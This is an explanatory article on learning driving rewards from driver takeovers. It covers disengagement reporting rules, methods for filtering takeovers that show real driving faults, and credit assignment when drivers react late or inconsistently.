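# Learning a driving reward from driver takeovers, and updating it as the driving policy changes

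## Driver takeovers as feedback: the setting and the basic ideas

Most cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves still carry a person who can take back control. The car can record each takeover, and engineers use these records to evaluate the driving software and train its next version. One way to train on them is to count each takeover against whatever the car was doing just before. Engineers derive a score, called a reward, from many takeovers, and the software learns to drive in a way that maximizes it.

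Suppose a car is driving itself down a two-lane street while a driver watches the road. Without slowing, it drifts towards a lorry parked half on the kerb, so the driver brakes and steers round it. Any switch from automated to manual driving is a disengagement. When the human starts the switch, as in this example, the disengagement is a takeover, which robotics papers usually call an intervention.

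The simplest use of this event is to count it. Dividing the distance driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, a statistic that regulators and newspapers have used for years. The event can also serve as a demonstration, since the log records what a competent human did next and the software can learn to copy it. The third use, and the one discussed here, is as a penalty. The software learns to avoid what led up to the braking, whether or not the driver responded well.

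The choice between copying and penalising matters because drivers often take over late. A system that copies a driver who brakes hard two metres from a lorry learns to brake that late too. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover, and the researchers kept 11,162 of these segments. They marked the recorded path as a bad example wherever a takeover followed within six seconds. They then trained a scoring model on these examples and ordinary good driving, and used it to pick better paths for the driving policy to learn from. They tested the policy in scenes rebuilt from real drives, using closed-loop tests, in which the policy's own actions determine what it meets next. Copying the logs raised the success rate from 70.87%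 to 75.30%, and the full method raised it to 81.60%. The full method also moves the driver's correction earlier in time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) do without a reward in *TakeAD* because they consider it inherently difficult to model one explicitly from takeover data. They train the software first to copy the expert's response and then to prefer that response to its own choice. The expert was a program in a simulator with perfect knowledge of the scene. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the software's by more than a fixed amount. Human drivers, unlike this program, can get distracted or nervous, so modeling a reward from their takeovers is probably harder.

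### Policy, reward and value

We divide the drive into short time steps. At each step the car is in a situation s (its speed, its lane and the distance to the lorry) and takes an action a (steering, throttle or brake, each by some amount). The policy, written π(a | s), is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, usually by giving a probability to each action. In the example, the policy gives too much probability to carrying on when a lorry is close ahead.

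A reward function r(s, a) gives each situation and action a number. The plainest one for takeovers is −1 at the step where the driver takes control and 0 everywhere else. When engineers fit the function to data instead of writing it down, it is a reward model; a cost model is the same thing with the sign reversed. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

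where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the two ends of the scale: with γ at 0 the learner cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes more far-sighted.

The value of a situation is the total future reward expected if a given policy drives on from there. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this as V^π(s), and uses Q^π(s, a) for the value of taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a step lasts half a second and the drifting car is certain to provoke a takeover. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.81 one second before the braking and −0.43 four seconds before. With γ = 0.99, the value at four seconds is −0.92. The discount factor therefore determines how much the takeover lowers the value of earlier situations,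 when the car could still have moved over comfortably.

The value V^π depends on the policy π as well as on the reward. If a better policy drives the car and moves over in good time, the same spot four seconds short of the lorry has a value of 0, even though the reward function is unchanged. Reward and value are easy to confuse in takeover data, because whether a situation leads to a takeover four seconds later also depends on how the particular policy drove during those four seconds.

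Imitation learning fits the policy to recorded actions, such as the driver's braking, and needs no reward. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns more reward, so it can in principle find behaviour that appears in no log, such as easing left long before this driver would have reacted. Ordinarily the learner discovers which actions earn more reward by trying them. A car company cannot let a half-trained policy drift towards lorries on public roads, so it relies heavily on off-policy learning, which trains the new policy on data from a different one, either an earlier software version or the human driver. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares off-policy learning to animals learning by watching others.

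Data collected that way reflect the habits of whoever was driving. A policy's state distribution is how often it brings the car into each kind of situation. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this distribution from the policy and the way the environment responds to its actions. The drifting policy is often too close to parked vehicles. A policy that moves over early is rarely too close to them, but it spends more time near the centre line, facing oncoming traffic.

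### Why not write the reward by hand?

Engineers have tried to write driving rewards by hand, with poor results. A good drive makes progress, avoids collisions, obeys the law, keeps the passenger comfortable and does not endanger or annoy people outside the car, and the reward has to combine all of that into a single number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 publications. In 13 of them, they found terms that reward a style of driving instead of its outcome, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes can discourage the car from moving over even when that is the sensible response to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably at the roadside. They also found no research on how to measure whether one driving reward matches people's interests better than another.

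The relative sizes of the reward terms also cause trouble. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car loses a little reward for every moment without progress. Suppose the car loses 0.1 per step for standing still and 10 for a crash, with no discounting. Waiting for more than 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second, then loses more reward than driving into the obstacle at once. Two of the publications in the review penalise hard braking for comfort, and such a reward would have penalised the driver in the lorry example for the braking that prevented the collision.

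A takeover avoids much of this. The driver has already weighed comfort against risk and the law against the circumstances, and expresses that judgement by pressing a pedal, so nobody needs to pay annotators to grade the video. Takeovers also happen where the current software is weak. In the logs of Ren and colleagues, for example, obstacle avoidance accounted for 22.3% of takeovers. LaND, a method published in 2020, applied the same idea to a small robot, which learned to drive along pavements from its disengagements.

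The signal is crude, though, because the log records when the driver took over but not why. A minute without a takeover may mean that the driving was good or that the driver was not paying attention.

### Who takes over, and from what kind of car

The system starts some disengagements itself, when it detects a failed sensor or a situation beyond its limits and asks the driver to take control. These events mostly record problems the software could already detect. The driver who brakes for the lorry provides information the software lacked, because it had detected no problem. Driver-started events are therefore more informative for learning a reward, but they are also less reliable because they depend on the driver's reasons for intervening.

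Those reasons depend on who is in the driver's seat. In a private car with supervised driver assistance, the customer must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. Customers take over when the car frightens them, but also when they change their minds about the route or want to park. Some manufacturers, such as Tesla, prompt them for a reason afterwards. Customers also differ in their takeover threshold, the amount of bad driving they will tolerate before taking control. A robotaxi under test carries a safety driver, an employee with training and instructions. Safety drivers behave more uniformly, but a change in their instructions can shift the whole fleet's threshold at once. The production fleet of Ren and colleagues had both ordinary drivers and safety testers at the wheel.

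### California's disengagement reports

California's reporting rules made disengagement figures public. The state legalised road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required testing companies to report disengagements annually since its 2014 regulations, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the legal definition included both kinds of disengagement, those in which the technology detected its own failure and those in which safety required the test driver to take over at once. The reports excluded systems below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, including supervised driver assistance, which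 is Level 2.

Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and Cruise 12,221. In its press release *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), the campaign group Consumer Watchdog gave 2025 figures of 60,682 for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro. These figures are a poor basis for comparing how well the companies' cars drove. Zoox's 2025 figure rests on 20 disengagements and Waymo's on 174, and the ratio takes no account of where the cars drove or what the companies told their safety drivers to do. The California DMV itself said that it had not designed the disengagement reports for comparing companies.

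Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, went further in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* and called such comparisons "worse than meaningless". He pointed out that a company that wants to look good can log easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. Companies had a different complaint, telling the DMV that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons and do not indicate a failure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted this and dropped the requirement. The companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their point is sound. It is an equally good argument against reducing the software's reward for every takeover, since that would also penalize routine ones.

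The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, and the main reporting duties apply from 120 days after they took effect. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test with a safety driver must report each month every case in which the driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each entry needs a time, a location and a cause in plain language. Companies must also report:

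- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to drive or retrieve them
- braking by the automated system harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that takes off 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher
- miles driven in autonomous mode
- crashes, in the federal format.

The lorry takeover might now not appear in any public record. It doesn't count as a braking event because the driver braked, not the system, and it doesn't count as a system failure if the company decides that nothing malfunctioned. The company's own logs can still include it, and engineers learn a reward from those logs.

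### The training cycle

Learning from driver takeovers is a loop. A first policy, π₁, drives the fleet. The cars record the takeovers, and engineers fit a reward, r₁, to the records and train a second policy, π₂, to score well on r₁. The company then deploys π₂, and the takeovers that occur while it drives become the data for the next round.

Liu and colleagues repeat their version of this loop several times. In each round they collect new takeovers from the current policy and build comparisons from its latest outputs, so they have no old reward model to carry forward. A team that fits a reward model can keep using it indefinitely, but r₁ reflects only drivers' judgments of π₁.

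Suppose training has worked and π₂ pulls out early to pass the lorry, which puts the car over the centre line with a van coming the other way. π₁ was rarely in that position, so r₁ was learned from few or no takeovers there and may score the manoeuvre as faultless. The driver may disagree, and after some weeks with a better car may also be more trusting, or more demanding, than when the first records were made. The central question is whether the reward learned in the first round still holds in the second.

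## Collecting takeovers and finding those that show a driving fault

Many takeovers are routine, so engineers have to pick out the ones that show a driving fault before learning a reward from the log. They can do this only if the car saved enough data about each takeover.

### What a usable record holds

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 disengagements from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the switch to manual driving and the 10 seconds after. It contains video of the road ahead, the car's speed and acceleration, the driver's steering and pedal inputs, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front, and signals from the driving software, including its target acceleration.

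The software's plan matters because a takeover stops the car from carrying it out. Suppose the car in the lorry example had already planned to steer out half a second after the driver took over. The takeover would then be early, and a penalty would apply to driving that was about to be fine. Outside researchers often cannot see the full plan. In about two-thirds of the ADAS-TO clips, the manufacturer's own system was driving, and Wang and Zhou had no access to its choice of which vehicle to follow.

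The record also needs separate times for the driver's first input and for the switch to manual driving. In 65.6% of the events with braking or steering, the driver started before the system switched off, although the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. The record should also continue past the switch to capture the most dangerous moment. When drivers braked, the average time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

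The published file list for ADAS-TO includes neither the software version nor the driver's reason. Without the version, engineers cannot tell which policy the driver was reacting to, so they can mistakenly count takeovers from π₁ as evidence against π₂. The reason is harder to get than the version, because the signals show that the driver braked near a lorry, but only the driver knows whether the lorry was the cause.

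### Why drivers switch the system off

A driving reward should penalise planning faults. At least five other causes can produce a similar entry in the log:

| Cause | Example | What the record may show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fault | The car keeps drifting towards a parked lorry | A planned path with too little room, or planned braking that comes too late |
| Wrong route | The navigation picks a closed street | The driver turns off the planned route |
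| Preference | The driver wants to go faster than the limit | A press on the accelerator, which the same driver repeats on similar roads |
| End of the trip | The driver backs into a space at home | The car stops close to its destination |
| Habit | The driver always takes over before a certain junction | The same driver at the same place, whatever the car is planning |
| Accident of touch | The driver's knee knocks the wheel | A short input, after which the driver switches the system back on |

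A record often fits more than one row. A driver who brakes before a junction may be correcting a fault or following a habit that began with a fault two software versions ago.

Engineers also have to remove the disengagements that the system started. Drivers look for information after these, and Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) suggest in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* that it may be about the disengagement or the state of the automation. This step can be uncertain, since Wang and Zhou found no recorded driver input for 12 disengagements in one sample of 308 that occurred behind a slower vehicle.

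Most of what researchers know about why drivers take over comes from naturalistic studies, which record people on their ordinary drives. *Driver behavior and the use of automation in real-world driving* (Gershon et al., 2021) is one such study, about Cadillac's hands-free system, Super Cruise. Its results were not what researchers would have expected, according to *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021). Drivers and the system passed control back and forth thousands of times, so switching to manual driving is routine in such a car.

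Gershon's team reviewed 428 disengagements by 14 drivers and sorted the driver-initiated ones into strategic decisions about the trip, manoeuvres such as changing lanes, and moment-to-moment control of the car. Disengagements in either of the last two categories can result from a planning fault. The team inferred the reasons from the recordings because the drivers had not given any.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports drivers' own reasons for intervening. Seventeen Porsche employees each commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed but left the steering to them. After every intervention, they spoke the reason into a phone. The study collected 3,335 interventions over 4,334 km, one every 1.7 minutes. These include small corrections such as raising the set speed, so not all of them were takeovers in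 the sense used here.

With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference. The most common type was a change of speed on a straight road, and in about 85% of those changes the driver wanted to exceed the legal limit. If the reward counts these speed changes as corrections of faults, the car learns to speed. Another 27.7% of interventions came from the limits of the system, mostly at junctions and red lights that its engineers had not designed it to handle. Wrong input data, such as a missed vehicle or a misread speed limit, accounted for 12.3%. In those cases the planner's action may have been reasonable given the data it received, and the sensing software needs fixing. Another 2.3% of interventions were unintentional.

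The drivers seem to have made a similar distinction. Those who intervened more often in conditions the system was built for were less satisfied with it (a rank correlation of −0.57 between satisfaction and interventions per drive). Interventions outside those conditions had no significant relation to satisfaction. This is weak evidence, from 17 people at one company, but it supports separating takeovers caused by design limits from those caused by bad driving.

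ADAS-TO does not include drivers' spoken reasons for taking over, but it covers far more drivers. Wang and Zhou sorted its clips by what the car visibly did. Turns (4,192), lane changes (2,581) and stops at lights or signs (3,090) made up 60% of the clips. In another 6,329 the car kept its lane or followed another vehicle, and 254 were unusual or unclear. These labels do not show who was at fault. A takeover at a red light is routine if the system cannot recognise traffic lights, but it may be the most serious event in the log if the maker sells the system as able to stop at them.

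Reviewers do not fully agree on such labels either. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the two sets matched 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 56% of the time. The disagreement also affects any test of an automatic filter against human labels.

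To see whether the car's driving helped explain the disengagements, Wang and Zhou compared it with human braking. They fitted a braking rule to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. Braking in this rule depends mainly on looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. At 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 4 m/s, looming is 0.1 per second and the rule brakes at about 1.3 m/s². They then started the rule from the automated car's actual state, ran it for one second, and measured how much more looming the car had allowed than the rule would have.

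For each extra 0.01 per second, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher, so disengagements do tend to follow late braking by the car. But the measure is a weak filter. Adding it to a model that already used speed and closing rate raised the model's chance of ranking a moment just before a disengagement above an ordinary one from 75.6% to only 76.5%.

### DRARL: looking for something unusual before the takeover

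Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the sorting for robotaxis in *DRARL*. They assume that a learned policy tends to fail in situations unlike those it trained on, which they call out-of-distribution. If another road user behaved unusually before the takeover, they treat that behavior as the reason for it. Otherwise, they class the takeover as casual and discard it.

The test goes through the road users in the recording one by one:

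1. A prediction model, trained on the policy's own driving history, takes the recent movements in the scene and generates 1,000 positions that this road user might reach one second later.
2. The method fits a smooth probability distribution to those positions.
3. It looks up the position the road user actually reached. If the probability is below 0.01%, the situation counts as out-of-distribution.
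4. It repeats this from the takeover back to the start of the recording. The first out-of-distribution moment is the start of the reason, and the takeover is its end.

In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. The method marked that point as the start of the reason for the takeover.

Zhou and colleagues then rebuild the scene in a simulator and train the policy in it. Each simulated run uses one of two versions, chosen at random. In one, the pedestrian repeats the recorded dash and reacts to the car only afterwards. In the other, the pedestrian follows the recording until just before the dash and then behaves normally, which usually means not dashing. This trains the policy on the dangerous case without teaching it that every pedestrian is about to run. The reward is handwritten, with terms for speed, progress and collisions, so the takeovers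 affect which situations the policy trains on but not how the simulator scores it.

For the evaluation, they studied 2,843 disengagements from Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a sudden cut-in. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all 200.

| Training method | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
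|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random start for the reason | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. The policy with randomly chosen starts got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases, compared with 18% for DRARL, so it had avoided many collisions by hardly moving. Starting the practice at the moment of the takeover barely helped, because the mistake had already happened.

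The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. Zhou and colleagues had no confirmed casual takeovers, so they treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual takeovers. The method correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them, and in 99.7% once they ignored road users more than 20 metres away. But drivers may well take over without good reason in busy scenes, where someone nearby has moved a little oddly, and random frames of normal driving underrepresent such scenes. In a simulated test with rubbish on the road that the car's sensors had missed, the method correctly found no planning fault in 94.7% of 600 frames. Zhou and colleagues gave examples of the method detecting real faults, but no detection rate. They also did not train a policy with the casual takeovers left in, so the benefit of discarding them is unmeasured.

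The method also misses planning faults in situations that the prediction model predicts correctly. For example, a lorry parked half on the kerb stays where it is, as the model predicts, so DRARL would class the driver's braking as casual and throw away a real planning fault. And because the prediction model learns from the policy's own history, the label can change when the policy does. After a later version has encountered enough pedestrians darting out, the same recording may no longer count as out-of-distribution, even if the car still handles it badly.

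### Asking the driver: Tesla's 2026 prompt

A company can also ask drivers why they took over. Since 2023, Tesla has let drivers leave a voice message after taking over from Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised driving system. In its release notes for FSD v14.3.2, Tesla asked drivers to help by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over". Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026) reproduces these notes under the date 23 April 2026.

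That wording doesn't convey how persistent the prompt was. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* reports that the old prompt disappeared after a few seconds, while the new one stayed until the driver picked a reason or recorded a voice note, even when the car was in Park. It also reports that Tesla added the line to the notes only after the change had reached drivers.

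Requiring an answer gives Tesla a reason for almost every takeover, not only for those that moved someone to send a message, and it gets the reason before the driver forgets. The answers appear to have had some influence. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had named parking as the main reason for takeovers and announced that FSD would learn drivers' parking habits at places such as home and work. That is a good use of the data, since many drivers who took over to park probably wanted a feature the car lacked and had no complaint about its driving.

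The objections are that the prompt can distract drivers and that it collects bad answers. It appeared just after the driver had taken control, when the road may have needed their full attention. Drivers told Electrek that they tapped any option to clear the screen. Others pressed the microphone button twice to send an empty voice note, until Tesla blocked that shortcut in June. In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the writer describes sometimes taking over to back into a charging space and usually choosing "Preference", although the driving had been satisfactory.

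False answers do the most harm in the rarest category. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes owners so irritated that they chose "Critical" every time. If 5 of every 100 takeovers are critical, and drivers also press "Critical" out of annoyance in 10 of the others, only a third of the takeovers with that label are actually critical.

Tesla also kept changing the options. The menu began with Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other, and Navigation soon replaced Other. By June the choices were Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other. A driver who disliked a rough ride could choose "Comfort" in April but had to choose "Other" in June. In training data from both months, comfort complaints would therefore disappear even if the ride had not changed.

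Tesla removed the menu in FSD v15 without giving a reason. The new version began reaching a first group of US cars in November 2026, with wide release due in December, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The April release notes also describe reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet, but Tesla didn't say in them whether drivers' answers affected the reward.

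### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 takeovers, of which 400 show a driving fault. A filter that keeps 90% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600 passes on 360 takeovers that show a fault and 120 that don't. This raises the share that show a fault from 40% to 75%, but the filter also discards 40 takeovers that show one.

If the filter loses those 40 takeovers at random, the engineers just have slightly less data. But if all 40 involve parked vehicles, as they might with a test like DRARL's, the reward never penalises driving too close to a parked lorry. This can happen even when nearly all the takeovers the filter keeps are genuine cases, so engineers also need to have people review a sample of the ones it threw away.

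As the driving policy improves, the share of real faults among the takeovers the filter keeps also falls, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. Suppose the next policy causes only 100 faults in 1,000 takeovers, because drivers still park, change their minds and knock the wheel as often as before. The same filter now keeps 90 of the faults and 180 other takeovers, so only a third of what it keeps is genuine. A team that keeps using the old filter will mostly penalise acceptable driving.

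### What no filter can recover

A filter can only sort the takeovers that happened, and drivers choose where to use the system. Someone who distrusts it near a school may switch it off one street early every morning. The log then contains a takeover on a quiet street and no automated driving outside the school, where the software might have done badly. Drivers who leave it on there are probably more trusting than average and slower to take over, so their takeovers are likely to undercount the software's faults.

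The system's design also limits where drivers can use it. Super Cruise, for instance, works only on compatible highways. Schwager and colleagues reduced the effect of drivers' own choices by asking participants to use the system as much as possible, but a manufacturer cannot expect this of customers. Recording manual driving as well at least shows where people left the system off. Wang and Zhou, whose clips begin only 10 seconds before a disengagement, point out that estimating how often takeovers occur would require continuous records of driving.

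The other gap is that a driver who doesn't take over may not approve of the driving. Suppose drivers notice 80 of every 100 faults and take over for half of those. The remaining 60 faults lead to no takeover, so a filter has nothing to examine, and the simple reward from the first section scores them 0, the same as good driving. In Schwager's study, 13 of the 17 participants were satisfied with the car's behaviour where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. Those participants knew they were in a study and had to keep watching to steer.

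Ordinary drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports on a month-long study with MIT in which 20 volunteers took both hands off the wheel and fiddled with electronics more often as their trust grew. An extreme case may have occurred in October 2026, when a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, although investigators have not confirmed that it was active. If he was right, he could not have taken over, so a penalty that depends on takeovers would have missed the fault.

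The manufacturer can also change how readily drivers take over. A prompt to explain each takeover makes taking over more of a nuisance. Tesla's May update, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), also began showing drivers the distance they had covered without an intervention and their longest streak, which gives them a reason to tolerate slightly worse driving. Tesla then removed the prompt in the same release that upgraded the driving network, so a change in the number of takeovers between v14 and v15 could come from the new network, the removal of the prompt, or both.

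## Dating the mistake when drivers react late or inconsistently

Even when a takeover shows a real driving fault, its timestamp is misleading, because the driver reacts only after the mistake. Suppose the car in the lorry example makes ten decisions a second, and the mistake is a small turn of the wheel that starts the drift. The driver brakes 15 steps later. By then the car may have begun to steer back, and in that case a penalty on only the last step before the takeover discourages the correction. Deciding which earlier steps should carry the penalty is called credit assignment.

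### Why takeovers come late

Reaction time explains only part of the delay. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report that people supervising a simulated car sometimes did not react in time. At other times they saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover, and some of their takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Supervisors may also wait longer as they come to trust the policy.

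Some takeovers may have no single mistake behind them. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm in three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They then scored the arm's actions with the value function of a separately trained policy. Relative to the best available action, the arm's choices scored about the same at takeovers as at other times. But takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the value of the situation had stopped rising or had fallen. In their model, a supervisor is likely to take over at step t when

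V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ,

which means that the last k steps have brought too little progress. Simulated supervisors that followed this rule produced the same ranking of six learning algorithms as real people did. A driver who loses patience with a car creeping up to a junction is probably reacting in this way, and no single moment of creeping is the mistake. The lorry takeover responds to something more sudden, so there is a moment to find.

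Delay also harms methods that only copy the driver. HG-DAgger, for example, learns from what the human does after taking over and ignores what came before. Zhu and colleagues trained it to control a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor and the same amount of data for each level of delay. Its reward was 4,165 when the supervisor took over promptly, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with long delay.

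### What a misplaced penalty teaches

With a penalty of 1 at the takeover and a discount factor of γ, a mistake n steps earlier carries γⁿ:

| Discount factor | Mistake 15 steps earlier | Step 100 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.25 for making progress would outweigh the penalty on the mistake. With 0.99, most of the penalty reaches the mistake, but over a third of it also reaches the driving ten seconds before the takeover, which was probably fine. The factor applies per step, so its effect also depends on how many decisions the car makes each second. At 20 decisions a second, the same 1.5 seconds is 30 steps, and with a factor of 0.9 the penalty on the mistake is only 0.04.

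Penalties on steps where the car made no mistake do less harm than the table suggests, because a policy learns from the differences between actions. If nothing the car does after the drift begins can prevent the takeover, all its later actions have equally low values and training gives it no reason to change them. The car had a better alternative only at the start of the drift, when it could have stayed in its lane, with a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying in the lane at that step is 0.86 higher than the value of drifting. A learner with accurate values can therefore date the mistake by itself. But learning accurate values requires records of what happens when the car stays in its lane from almost the same position, and it requires drivers to respond consistently to the same driving.

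Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, measured the effect of late interventions. Their supervisor was a program that stopped a simulated run a fixed number of steps after a bad enough action. RLIF, a method that uses the takeover itself as the penalty, succeeded in 62% of runs with no delay, 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. The drop at 32 steps is clear, but the results for shorter delays go up and down and have wide margins of error.

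Discounting alone cannot explain that collapse, because the discount factors that Pronovost and colleagues list, 0.98 and 0.99, still leave 52% and 72% of the penalty after 32 steps. They attribute the decline to credit assignment, because a longer delay puts more harmless actions between the bad one and the stop. Their method, which also keeps the new policy close to the one it started from, succeeded in at least 99% of runs at every delay.

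A misplaced reward can be worse than a misplaced penalty, because it encourages the mistake. If the driver steers round the lorry and the trip ends well, a learner that rewards every step for the good ending also rewards the drift. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) warns against this and uses the final outcome only to judge what the policy did after the human handed back control.

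The same leak occurs when a method rewards the human's corrections. With a bonus of 1 at the takeover and γ = 0.99, the mistake 15 steps earlier gains 0.86 in value. Teegavarapu and colleagues give such a bonus to steer the robot towards what people tried, and they prevent the leak by training two value estimates. The first includes the bonus and guides the policy, but it takes the value of the next situation from the second, which leaves the bonus out. The bonus therefore cannot spread to the steps before the correction.

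### How much the timing varies

If every driver reacted exactly 1.5 seconds late, engineers could move each penalty back by 15 steps. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people time their takeovers, using 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over.

For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of marks differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 46 metres in that time.

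Because the videos were identical at each viewing, the spread must come from the operators. But after the first viewing they knew how each video ended, so they may have placed their marks earlier in later viewings. Watching a video also differs from sitting in a moving car. The exact figures probably don't carry over to drivers, although drivers are unlikely to be perfectly consistent.

### Learning the whole range of outcomes

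Zhang and colleagues accept that the same action will sometimes lead to a takeover and sometimes not, and they train the robot to be wary of such actions. They don't try to work out when the mistake happened.

The robot receives +10 for completing the task and −1 for a safety violation or on the step just before a takeover. The discount factor is 0.97. An ordinary learner would estimate each action's average return (the discounted total of rewards from then on). GAINS instead estimates the distribution of returns, using 25 quantiles from each of two networks. A quantile is the level below which a given share of the returns fall. GAINS discards the highest estimates when it updates the networks, because learners of this kind tend to overestimate returns.

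The robot draws several candidate actions from its policy. For each one, it averages the lower quantiles of the return, the bottom 50% or 70% depending on the task, and then it takes the action with the highest average. Suppose action A always returns 6, while action B returns 9 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest. Both average 6, but the worst half of B's returns averages only 3, so the robot chooses A.

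In simulation, people decided when to take over and a trained program then made the correction. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. They had helped RLIF by giving it the same rewards for success and penalties for safety violations as GAINS. With real robot arms, GAINS reached over 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug within 35 to 60 minutes. They suggest RLIF did poorly with the plug because people could not see it well and took over late or inaccurately.

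It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from handling inconsistent timing. Success at arranging boxes fell by 13.4% without the cautious choice of actions, and by 30.7% without a change to the training loss that is unrelated to when people take over. That change lets the large reward for success spread faster. Replacing the distribution of returns with a single average also hurt performance, but returns vary for reasons other than timing, such as whether the robot completes the task.

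These tasks all involve robot manipulation. A robot arm can usually pause without danger, but a car that always prefers the action with the least bad outcome might hesitate at a junction with traffic behind it. Too much caution slowed learning even for the arm. In a cube-picking task, success after 4,000 training steps was 10% lower when Zhang and colleagues used only the bottom 10% of quantiles than when they used the bottom 70%.

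### Marking a window before the takeover

An older approach is to treat a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad. Sirius, a robot-learning method from 2023, gives the steps in such a window no weight when it trains a policy to copy the logs. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented in *Learning from Interventions* in 2020, goes further and learns to avoid them. It fits a cost Q(s, a) to each situation and action, and the car chooses the action with the lowest cost. The records constrain that cost in three ways, where B is a fixed limit:

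- Q(s, a) ≤ B while the human lets the car drive, except just before a takeover
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during the correction, where a is the human's action and a′ is any other.

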